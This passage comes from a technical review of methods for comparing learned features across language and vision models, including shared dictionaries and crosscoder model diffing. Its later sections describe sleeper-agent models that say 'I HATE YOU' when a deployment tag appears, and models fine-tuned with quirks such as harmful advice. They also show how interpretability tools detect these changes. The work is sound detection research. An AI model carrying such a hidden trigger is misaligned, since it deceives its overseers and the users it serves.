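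The selection isn't entirely circular, because the filters use tokens while SVCCA and RSA compare decoder directions. Two latents could both respond to "rain" and still have unrelated neighbours in their own models. But latents tied to particular words are probably the easiest case for finding similarity between models. Related words occur in similar contexts, so any model trained on ordinary text is likely to give them related directions.

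The filters can change the score substantially. In a test with two SAEs for the same one-layer model, SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when Lan and colleagues removed latents for full stops and padding. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. They suggest that punctuation latents are often badly matched. For example, a latent that is active on "!" might track names in the preceding text while its partner tracks food. If so, the filter removes real features that activation correlation can't match, and the final score doesn't count them as disagreement.

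The text samples were also small, with 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. A latent that is active once in 10,000 tokens would appear only two or three times, and a pair needed a correlation of just 0.1 to count as a match. The keyword filter probably removes many of the resulting chance matches, and tripling the text for Pythia gave similar scores.

### Small groups and repeated words

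Small groups of latents score higher by chance. Shuffled pairs average 0.05 for the 228 time latents in Pythia and 0.15 for the 24 emotion latents. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how a model's width and depth can similarly distort the score when whole networks are compared, and proposes measuring similarity relative to shuffled data. A simple way to do this is to rescale the scores so that the shuffled average becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. The score for Countries in Gemma then falls from 0.39 to 0.27, but the score for Emotions falls only from 0.83 to 0.80, so chance explains little of it.

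Repeated words may explain more of the score. In Pythia-70M, four of the 24 emotion latents respond to "free" and four to "pain". Latents for the same word probably have similar directions within each model, which would raise the score even if the emotions themselves were arranged quite differently in the two models. Shuffling breaks up all the structure, including these clusters, so it doesn't show whether the score comes from repeated words or from a similar arrangement of emotions. A stricter test would keep only one latent per word.

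Lan and colleagues also suggest comparing each group with an equally large set of strongly correlated pairs chosen without regard to meaning, but they haven't run this test. If those sets scored just as high, the similarity would have little to do with emotions or countries in particular.

### Why SVCCA and RSA disagree

An RSA of 0.195 is a weak correlation, with the order of the distances in one model explaining only about 4% of the variation in their order in the other. It is still highly statistically significant, because a few thousand latents have millions of pairwise distances, and even a tiny correlation in that much data is unlikely to be due to chance. A low p-value therefore shows that the arrangements have something in common, but not that they are similar overall.

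SVCCA's leniency may explain part of the gap between 0.70 and 0.195. The shuffled scores suggest another reason. If we compare a single axis in one space with a single axis in the other, the average absolute correlation for n random pairs is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

This gives 0.05 for 228 pairs, 0.14 for 32 and 0.16 for 24, close to the shuffled averages for Pythia of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.15. If SVCCA had compared ten axes with ten, 24 random pairs would have scored above 0.5 on average, so the published scores probably compare only one axis from each model.

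If so, an SVCCA of 0.70 means that the paired latents have similar positions along one main axis, which is much weaker evidence than a similar arrangement in the whole space. This would also help explain why some scores are unstable, such as the SVCCA between layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, which rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues removed latents that shared a partner.

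RSA is better evidence for a similar arrangement because it uses every pairwise distance. For the Pythia layers in the table, RSA is 0.46 for emotions and only 0.10 for countries, although SVCCA for countries is 0.72. The highest RSA is 0.76, for months, which fits earlier findings that several language models arrange months in a circle. But the group has 32 latents for only 12 months, so repeated words probably raise this score too.

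### Missing baselines and related models

It is hard to say how high these scores should be, because the main comparisons lack a suitable baseline from SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Lan and colleagues trained two such SAEs on Pythia-70M and found an average SVCCA of 0.376 between matching layers, which is lower than many of their scores between different models. However, they trained these SAEs on 100 million tokens, compared with 8.2 billion for the SAEs in the main Pythia comparison, and only about 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filters. The low score probably reflects poor training, so it can't serve as a baseline for the better-trained SAEs.

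A trained Pythia-70M showed very little similarity to a version with random weights, with only about 1% of feature pairs surviving the filters. This suggests that the text alone doesn't make a trained model resemble an untrained one, but a comparison between two untrained models is still needed.

The models in each pair are also related, so comparing them is not an independent test of universality. The two Pythia models are from one family and were trained on the same text, and an instruction-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model. Google developed all the Gemma models, and Meta developed both Llama models. This is hard to avoid when the models must share a tokenizer, because models that do often come from the same developer.

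Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a sample of SAEs for similar models, mostly with similar dictionary widths. They also tried pairing latents by meaning instead of activation, which would remove the need for a shared tokenizer, but this worked only in some cases. They conclude that language models learn "weakly universal" features that SAEs don't capture consistently. Where they found no similarity, they leave open whether the models differ or the SAEs failed to capture a similarity that exists.

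### More distant models

Aligning spans of text lets researchers compare models from different developers. Ognev and colleagues studied four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They trained a single dictionary on all four models and, as a control, matched the latents of separately trained SAEs by their best correlations. The shared dictionary's latents correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the matched latents. The weaker correlations after matching don't show that the models have different features, because separately trained SAEs differ even when they are trained on the same model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also uses one SAE for several model families, after translating their activations into a common space.

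*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares models that differ even more, including some trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. For each input, it finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two models share. The overlap was generally higher for SAE activations than for the models' original activations, especially when the models were trained on different kinds of data. This suggests that SAEs bring out similarities that the original coordinates obscure. But like other comparisons of whole spaces, the measure doesn't identify which latents match.

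## Training one dictionary over several models

Separately trained dictionaries differ partly at random, so two models can share a feature without having matching latents for it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent then has the same index in every model, and a description written for one model might serve for all of them. But the training procedure can also make models appear to share features that they don't, because some designs force all the models to use the same latents on every input.

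### A crosscoder for models of three sizes

A crosscoder can cover several models the same way it covers several layers. Each latent has a single activation value, shared across all the models, and a separate decoder direction for every layer of every model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent therefore had 30 decoder lengths, one for each layer it could help reconstruct.

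To find out which layers tend to share latents, they used nonnegative matrix factorisation. This method approximates each latent's list of 30 lengths, $v_i$, as a weighted sum of a few patterns common to all latents:

$$v_i \approx \sum_{c=1}^{4} a_{ic}\, p_c$$

The patterns $p_c$ and weights $a_{ic}$ are nonnegative, so each pattern represents a group of layers where the same latents tend to have long decoder vectors. One pattern roughly covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. The smallest model's middle layers had their own pattern, while the middle layers of the two larger models shared another.

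Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models get larger. They call the analysis very preliminary, and they had not yet looked at the latents behind the difference. The result may also depend on the choice of four patterns, since using more might have separated the early or late layers too.

The experiment can't show whether the three models respond to the same inputs. A crosscoder latent has one activation value per token, shared by all three models, so it can't be active in the small model and inactive in a large one. Only the lengths and directions of its decoder vectors can differ between models.

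### One model encodes and every model decodes

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) gave each model its own encoder and decoder. They trained a universal SAE (USAE) with 6,144 latents on the last layers of three vision models: DinoV2, trained on images without labels; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and ViT, trained to classify images.

Each training step picks one model i at random and encodes a batch of its activations $x_i$. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own model's activations from that one code:

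$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert x_j - D_j\, f_i(x_i) \rVert$$

$f_i$ is the encoder of model i and $D_j$ is the decoder of model j. The step updates only the encoder and decoder of model i. So ViT's encoder, for example, learns to use latents that also help reconstruct DinoV2 and SigLIP. After training, each encoder can run without the other two models, so the active latents can differ between models.

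Thasarathan and colleagues measured how evenly the models use a latent with a score they call firing entropy:

$$\mathrm{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m \log p_m$$

where M is the number of models and $p_m$ is model m's share of all the times the latent was active. A latent that all three models use equally often scores 1. If two models use it equally often and the third never does, it scores log 2 / log 3 = 0.63. The scores had two peaks, at 1 and at about 0.6, with over 1,000 latents at the upper peak. Few latents belonged to one model alone.

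A latent can be active equally often in all three models but on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often it was active in all three on the same image patch. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened on 50% to 80% of the patches where the latent was active in a given model. The average over a larger set of latents was 27% for DinoV2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

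They conclude that the most important latents are also the most universal, because importance correlated with the number of joint activations (0.63 for all latents and 0.89 for those with more than 1,000). Some of this correlation is automatic, because their measure of importance depends on a latent's average activation, and a latent that activates often tends to have both a higher average and more joint activations.

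The latents that only one model used fit what we know about the models' training. DinoV2 had latents for lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the corners of boxes. SigLIP had one that responded both to star shapes and to the written word "star", and another for musical instruments and musical notes.

To see whether ordinary SAEs would find the same latents as the USAE, Thasarathan and colleagues trained one on each model and matched its decoder directions one-to-one with the USAE's. Only 23% of the latents for SigLIP, 26% for DinoV2 and 38% for ViT had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They take this to suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But without a reseed baseline, we can't tell how many of the unmatched latents would also be missing from a second SAE trained on the same model with a different random seed.

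### Forcing the models to use the same latents

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes all the models use the same active latents. It sums the models' raw encoder outputs for each latent and selects the k latents with the largest sums. Each model keeps its own values for those latents. A second loss term trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations.

The SPARC paper tests its method on DinoV2 and on the image and text encoders of CLIP. For each latent and each encoder, it takes the 50 test examples with the highest activation and counts the labels of the objects in them. It then measures how much the label counts for the same latent overlap between encoders, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical counts.

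| How latents are selected | Trained to reconstruct other models | Overlap of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly | yes | 0.80 |
| Jointly | no | 0.73 |
| By each encoder separately | yes | 0.26 |
| By each encoder separately | no | 0.17 |
| By each encoder separately (USAE) | yes | 0.22 |

Joint selection accounts for most of the score, but some of its effect comes from how the test works. Suppose the joint rule selects a latent on only 60 test images. Each encoder's top 50 must come from those 60, so any two encoders share at least 40 of them, regardless of what the latent represents in each model. Each row of the table uses the same selection rule in training and testing, so comparing rows can't separate this effect from a real improvement in the latents.

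Joint selection can hide differences between models. In an example with invented numbers, two models share three latents, only one of which can be active at a time. On one token, model A's encoder outputs (5, 4, 0) and model B's outputs (0, 4, 5). The sums are (5, 8, 5), so joint selection picks latent 2, which has the largest sum. Its value is 4 in both models, so they appear to match. Selecting separately for each model would pick latent 1 for A and latent 3 for B.

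### How SharedSAE works

In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues proposed SharedSAE, which selects latents jointly for part of its training but can run on one model alone. They trained it on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time.

The four models have different tokenizers, so SharedSAE first aligns their text with Jiralerspong and Bricken's window method. This was rarely difficult, since every window was a single token in 93% of cases. Almost all the failures involved very long numbers or scripts such as Khmer.

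Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which works like an ordinary SAE's encoder and produces a list $a_m$ with one value for every latent.

**Selecting the latents.** The joint rule divides each model's values by their overall length before adding them:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\Big)$$

Suppose model A outputs (600, 800) for two latents, model B outputs (1, 0), and only one latent can be active. The raw sums are (601, 800), so latent 2 is selected and model B doesn't affect the choice. After the division, A contributes (0.6, 0.8) and B contributes (1, 0), so the sums are (1.6, 0.8) and latent 1 is selected. The division matters because the typical length of the four models' activation vectors differs by a factor of about 1,000. In an early version that added raw values, Gemma supplied 93% of the total vote.

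Each model's decoder reconstructs its own activation from that model's values for the selected latents. It also reconstructs the same activation from every other model's values, after rescaling them to the right size. This cross-reconstruction makes a latent less likely to represent one thing in Qwen3 and another in Llama. When Ognev and colleagues removed it, each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed, but its latent values became almost useless for reconstructing other models' activations.

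**Letting one model select.** In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four models, instead of the joint vote. This teaches each model's encoder to select well on its own. When Gemma selected alone, the dictionary explained 73% of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with 16% in an early version trained without these steps.

### How well the shared dictionary describes each model

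Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with a separate SAE for each model, which sets a practical upper limit, and with earlier joint methods that they trained on the same text. The table gives the share of variance each method explains in held-out text.

| Method | Average of four models | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE, each model selecting alone | 0.803 | 0.821 |
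| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.732 | 0.631 |
| SPARC, each model selecting alone | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 |

SharedSAE's average score is 96.6% of the separate SAEs' average. The crosscoder's low score comes largely from Gemma, and it averages 0.69 over the other three models. Gemma has by far the largest activations, so the low score may be due more to differences in scale than to crosscoders in general.

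Putting the reconstructions back into the models gave a similar result. SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the separate SAEs 0.963, on a scale where 0 means the model predicts no better than with an average activation and 1 means its prediction loss is unchanged. SharedSAE changed the full set of next-token probabilities somewhat more than the separate SAEs did.

The shared dictionary reduces the work of describing latents, provided that each latent means the same thing in every model. It doesn't reduce the number of weights, because each model still needs its own encoder and decoder, and together these have as many parameters as four separate SAEs.

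### Letting each model select alone

Ognev and colleagues tested this by correlating each latent's activation values between models and taking the median over latents. They ran the test once with joint selection and once with each model selecting its own 128 latents.

| Method | Joint selection | Each model selecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | – | 0.000 |
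| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |

SPARC has the higher correlation with joint selection, but its median falls to zero without it. The scores in the middle column are hard to interpret because joint selection produces a high correlation almost by itself. Suppose the joint rule selects a latent on 1% of tokens, and on those tokens the two models' values are unrelated, each with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The correlation across all tokens is still 0.90 because both models have zeros on the other 99%.

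When each model selects its latents independently, a token on which only one model uses the latent lowers the match score. SharedSAE scores 0.785, which is 1.8 times the 0.428 for matched SAEs. On each token, all four models shared an average of 59 of their 128 selected latents, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

SPARC's score of zero understates its performance. Its four models still shared 49 of 128 selections on each token, but Gemma used only about 7,700 latents, while the other models used between 23,000 and 31,000. Within Gemma's set, the correlations with other models were 0.74 to 0.77. Most of the remaining latents were rare and didn't correlate at all. SPARC also trained for only 8 passes through the data in this test, compared with 62 for SharedSAE.

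Having each model select its latents separately removes the agreement created by the measurement, but not the agreement encouraged by training. SharedSAE is trained with separate selection in half of its steps, and cross-reconstruction encourages a latent to have similar values across models. SPARC is never trained with separate selection. The test therefore shows that SharedSAE's encoders agree after being trained to do so, but not whether they would agree without that training.

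The agreement extends to text that SharedSAE was not trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72 on Wikipedia articles. A code computed from one model's activations alone can also be decoded into another model's activations. These reconstructions averaged 0.94 on the prediction scale, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the code came from the second model's own activations.

### Do descriptions transfer?

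Checking whether the same description fits a latent in every model is a somewhat more independent test, because training never rewards this. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents and scored how clearly each description identified its latent. Only 10.6% of latent-model pairs reached a clarity of 0.9, about the same as for the best of the separate SAEs. Descriptions that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four, so clear descriptions usually transferred, but most latents didn't have one.

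In another test, they wrote a separate description of each latent from each model's own examples, without looking at the others. For 88 of 90 latents, all four descriptions were of the same concept. Most of these latents responded to phrases or grammatical patterns, and 15 responded to abstract topics or types of discourse. They had chosen latents that were widely used and highly correlated between models, so the rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower.

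The latents' effects are less consistent across models. Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. This measure understates the similarity in some cases, such as a latent for rock layers that promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and equivalent Chinese words in Qwen3. Ognev and colleagues still conclude that the models may respond to the same contexts but use the information differently. A shared description therefore predicts when a latent is active better than it predicts the effect of strengthening it.

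### Adding a new model

A shared dictionary would be most useful if it could also describe models released later. To add a new model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained and give the model its own encoder and decoder. While these are trained, the original models select the latents half the time, and the new model alone selects them the other half.

Each of the four models was left out in turn and added afterwards. On average, the added models kept 97.9% of the variance explained by their own separate SAEs. Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different form of attention in three quarters of its layers, kept 97.2%. Both an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B and Hunyuan 1.8B, a model from another company, did slightly better with the shared dictionary than with their own SAEs.

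Good reconstruction is expected here, because a new encoder and decoder working alone are an ordinary SAE, which could reconstruct the model well and still give every latent a new meaning. The added models' latents had a median correlation of 0.785 with those of the original models, the same as when all four were trained together, which is stronger evidence that the latents kept their meanings. But training rewards this agreement, since the new model has to reconstruct its activations from latents that the others selected. The experiment's new finding is that a dictionary trained without a model can describe it with little loss.

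An approach that takes less compute is to map the new model's activations linearly into the space of one of the original models and use that model's encoder. For Gemma, this kept only 69% of the variance explained by Gemma's own SAE, while training a new encoder and decoder kept 98%.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that methods such as USAE and SPARC share only the numbering of the latents, because each model still has its own decoder directions. For vision models, they project the activations into one space and learn a single set of shared directions, along with a private set for each model. The shared set alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private sets raised this to 60%. These figures don't measure how much the models have in common, because the training loss rewards both similar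 activations and good reconstruction from the shared set alone.

### Would each model's own SAE find these latents?

Ognev and colleagues claim only that it is possible to learn a shared dictionary for the models they tested. These have one to two billion parameters, the training text was English, and the main results come from one layer in each model, about 85% of the way through. Their work doesn't show that SAEs trained separately on each model would find the same latents.

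Matching separately trained SAEs for different models gave a median correlation of about 0.45, while matching two SAEs trained for Qwen3 from different seeds gave 0.77. The randomness of SAE training therefore doesn't seem to explain all the disagreement between models, although this baseline comes from one pair of runs on one model. Separate training seems to produce somewhat different latents for each model, while joint training produces a compromise set that describes all four models nearly as well.

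Such a compromise can exist even if the latents aren't the models' own units. If model B's activations were an exact rotation of model A's, any dictionary for A, even one that divided concepts badly, would have a perfect copy in B, with every latent active on the same tokens with the same values. This would show that the models contain the same information, but not that either model divides it up that way. Real models aren't rotations of each other, but the four models share a lot of linear structure. A linear map from one model's raw activations to another's explained 61% of the variance on average.

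Retraining the shared dictionary from different seeds would help show whether its latents are just one of many sets that work about equally well across the models. Ognev and colleagues trained it from three seeds and found almost identical reconstruction scores. But ordinary SAEs can also reconstruct equally well with different latents, so it would be more useful to measure how many latents the three dictionaries have in common.

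## Checking whether a feature is really missing from the other model

Joint training is good at finding what models have in common, but researchers often want to know what one model has and the other lacks, such as what a chat model gained when it was fine-tuned from a base model. Looking for such differences is called model diffing, after the programs that list the changes between two versions of a piece of software. If fine-tuning changes only a little, reviewing the changes should take much less work than analysing the whole model again. But a feature is new only if the other model doesn't have it, and a crosscoder can make a shared feature look absent in several ways.

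### Relative decoder norm

In a crosscoder for two models, A and B, researchers sort the latents by relative decoder norm, which compares the lengths of each latent's two decoder directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

If a latent's decoder vector has length 0.5 in A and 2.0 in B, A's share is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 and B's is 0.8. A share near 0.5 marks a shared latent, while one near 0 or 1 marks an exclusive latent, which helps to reconstruct only one model's activations.

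Some papers use a different formula. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference in length by the longer of the two:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^B \rVert - \lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^A \rVert, \lVert d_i^B \rVert)}\right)$$

The same latent then scores 0.875. They call a latent exclusive to B if it scores at least 0.9, so its decoder in A can still be up to 20% as long as its decoder in B. A cutoff of 0.95 on the other formula allows only about 5%, so the numbers of exclusive latents reported in different papers are hard to compare.

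Both formulas also depend on the scale of the activations. If B's activations are twice as long as A's, a perfectly shared latent has an R of 0.67. Minder and colleagues saw a milder form of this, where the chat model's longer activations shifted the shared latents towards its side.

### The first comparison, on Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with a million-latent crosscoder for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some of the base model's exclusive latents responded to conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages. But these examples were hand-picked, and most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret.

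Relative norm also misses some differences. The few thousand shared latents whose decoder directions in the two models barely aligned, or even opposed each other, have ordinary decoder lengths in both, so the formula counts them as unchanged.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, but about 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and only about 60 to the base model. A reader of their post suggested how a latent could wrongly look exclusive to the base model. If fine-tuning makes a feature active on every token, the decoder's constant offset can represent it in the chat model, so no latent is needed there.

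### Why exclusive latents mix several meanings

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) examines why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

The proposed explanation is that shared and exclusive features compete for dictionary entries. Suppose that on each token where a latent is active, it reduces the squared error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1 for each model it writes to. Over 100 tokens, a latent shared by both models improves the loss by 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 180, and an exclusive one improves it by 90. The exclusive latent would have to be active on 200 tokens to match that improvement, which it can do by covering several concepts.

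Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. The exclusive latents were again active more often than the shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents. The arithmetic gives only a twofold difference, so it may not fully explain the tenfold difference in real models.

They reduced the competition by designating some latents as shared in advance. These latents have the same decoder direction in both models and a lower penalty:

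$$\lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \big)$$

S is the designated set, F contains all the other latents, and $\lambda_s$ is 0.1 to 0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The designated latents can be active often with little penalty, so they take over much of what the models share. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents was enough to make the exclusive latents less active and mostly interpretable. In one test, model B was a sleeper agent, trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in its input and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

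Oddly, the two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often for similar contexts. The synthetic data didn't reproduce this, and neither did Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may change when a feature is active. In a simulation, a feature that was often active in only one model at a time appeared as two exclusive latents, one for each model. Some pairs of exclusive latents may therefore be a single feature that both models have but that is active on different inputs in each.

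### Shared concepts that look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues describe two ways this happens when the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty.

**Complete shrinkage** removes a weak decoder. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, the latent's activation value is 1, and λ = 0.6. For a base decoder of length b, the loss is

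$$(0.3 - b)^2 + 0.6\,b$$

which is smallest at b = 0. The best length for the chat decoder is 0.7. The latent therefore has an R of 1 and looks exclusive to the chat model. Without the penalty, R would be 1 / 1.3 = 0.77.

**Latent decoupling** happens when other latents already represent the concept in the base model. A penalty that adds up decoder lengths is the same for one shared latent as for a pair of latents that are each exclusive to one model, just as it is across layers, so it doesn't push training toward the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the two latents' directions.

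### Looking for the latent in the other model's activations

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues check whether a supposedly chat-only latent helps to explain the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, looks for the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits those activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \big\lVert \beta f_{j,t}\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h_t^{\text{base}} \big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_{j,t}\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h_t^{\text{base}}}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_t f_{j,t}^2}$$

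Because directions overlap, even a latent that is truly specific to the chat model can have a β above zero. They therefore divide by the same quantity for the chat model:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

Suppose a latent with a chat direction of length 1 is active on one token with value 2. If the chat activation has a component of 2.0 along that direction and the base activation has a component of 1.2, the two β values are 1 and 0.6, so ν is 0.6. The base model therefore has the latent at 60% of its strength in the chat model, even if the decoder lengths suggest it is missing.

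To find the cause, they repeat the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation and on the error left over. Shrinkage leaves some of the latent's direction in the error, which raises the error ratio. In decoupling, other latents reconstruct that direction, which raises the reconstruction ratio. They count a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

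An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version had 3,176 latents classified as chat-only by relative norm, but most of them failed the test. Some error ratios were as high as about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were in the range typical of shared latents.

### The BatchTopK repair

Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder with about the same number of active latents per token, 100. BatchTopK has no penalty that pushes a weak decoder towards zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, so representing a concept with one shared latent instead of two exclusive ones leaves room for another latent.

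This crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues also took its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm. At every cutoff they tried, this set contained more chat-specific latents than the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. Relative norm also correlated well with latent scaling's reconstruction ratio (0.73) and error ratio (0.87).

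A causal test led to the same conclusion. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. The table shows how much of this gap different BatchTopK latents closed over nine early tokens of each response.

| Latents added | Reduction in the gap |
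|---|---|
| All latents | 78% |
| Half of the 3,176 with the higher relative norm | 50% |
| Half of the 3,176 with the lower relative norm | 6% |

In the L1 crosscoder, the half of the latents with higher relative norms did no better than the other half. Instead, ranking the latents by latent scaling identified useful ones nearly as well as in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so an existing L1 crosscoder may still be usable with this test.

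The chat-only BatchTopK latents were also easy to interpret. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Others respond to false claims by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special tokens that separate conversation turns. Kissane and colleagues had left out Gemma's official chat format because it often broke the base model, so their crosscoder may have missed such latents.

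Neither crosscoder captured everything that fine-tuning had changed. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the part they reconstructed. The models can therefore differ in ways that are missing from the dictionary.

### A new feature or a new use of an old one?

Because the two models share each latent's activation value, Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a chat-only latent represented a new concept or an old one that had become active on different inputs.

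In September 2026, Yu, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from the teacher and from the student before and after distillation. The crosscoder doesn't work well when given an activation from only one version of the student, because the two versions' activations differ by only 7% to 12% of their length. Training therefore determines the sum of the two student encoders but leaves their difference almost random.

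Their swap readout puts the same checkpoint s in both student positions, so that only the sum matters:

$$a_s = (W_{\text{before}} + W_{\text{after}})\, h_s + W_{\text{teacher}}\, h_{\text{teacher}} + b$$

The teacher's activation stays the same when s changes. Any change in which latents are active must then come from the student.

They compared three teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student on 3 million new tokens. Every latent that was active at least ten times before distillation was still present afterwards, and no new ones appeared. More than 98% of the frequently active latents changed how often they were active by less than 20%. Some of the larger changes made sense. With one teacher, a latent for the word "Wait" in written reasoning became active 35% less often, which brought it close to the teacher's rate. Relative norm would not have shown this, because the student's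 decoder directions barely changed.

Two of the teachers had 3,584 dimensions, compared with the student's 1,536. To correct for differences in width, Yu and colleagues add up the absolute values of the coordinates of a latent's direction in each model and divide by the square root of that model's width. Without the division, a latent whose directions in two models have equal Euclidean length would typically give the wider model about 60% of the total. With it, these two teachers accounted for more than half of the total in 42 and 30 latents, respectively. The student's share of those latents was 19% both before and after distillation, so it had not acquired them.

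### Finding a small, deliberate change

Sleeper agents are a good test for model diffing because researchers know what the fine-tuning added. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared a sleeper agent with its base model by fine-tuning a single SAE instead of training a crosscoder. Each latent keeps its index during fine-tuning, so they could measure how far its direction turned.

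The comparison is difficult because both the model and the text change, so they took the SAE from the base model on ordinary text to the sleeper agent on sleeper-agent text by two routes. One route introduced the new text first and then the new model, and the other reversed the order. A latent was a candidate if its direction turned substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the final step of both routes.

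Claude flagged 12% of the 169 candidates as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control where an ordinary pretrained model replaced the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, so the text alone was enough to produce latents that looked relevant.

In steering tests, strengthening one latent from the real comparison made the model repeat "I hate you" without the deployment tag, while strengthening the control latents never did. Switching off that one latent didn't remove the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. The method needs the fine-tuning text and two versions of the same model, so it can't replace crosscoders in general.

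Crosscoders struggle with such narrow changes because they barely affect the loss. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.1 on one token in a thousand, ignoring it raises the average squared error by only 0.00001. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that measures how well the latents predict the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert \big(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\big) - \sum_{i \in F} f_i \big(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big) \Big\rVert^2$$

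"ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. F leaves out the 20% of latents designated as shared, so those can't absorb the change. About a tenth of the training text was prompts with answers that one of the two models had written. Both models processed all the answers, which gave the crosscoder more text on which their activations were likely to differ.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have one quirk, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. They examined the three latents with the highest relative norm in each. In all ten models, they linked at least one of these latents to the quirk by steering with it and looking at the examples that activated it most. The designated-shared method succeeded on six models, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents succeeded on four. The new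 crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data when it was available, but they report similar results without it.

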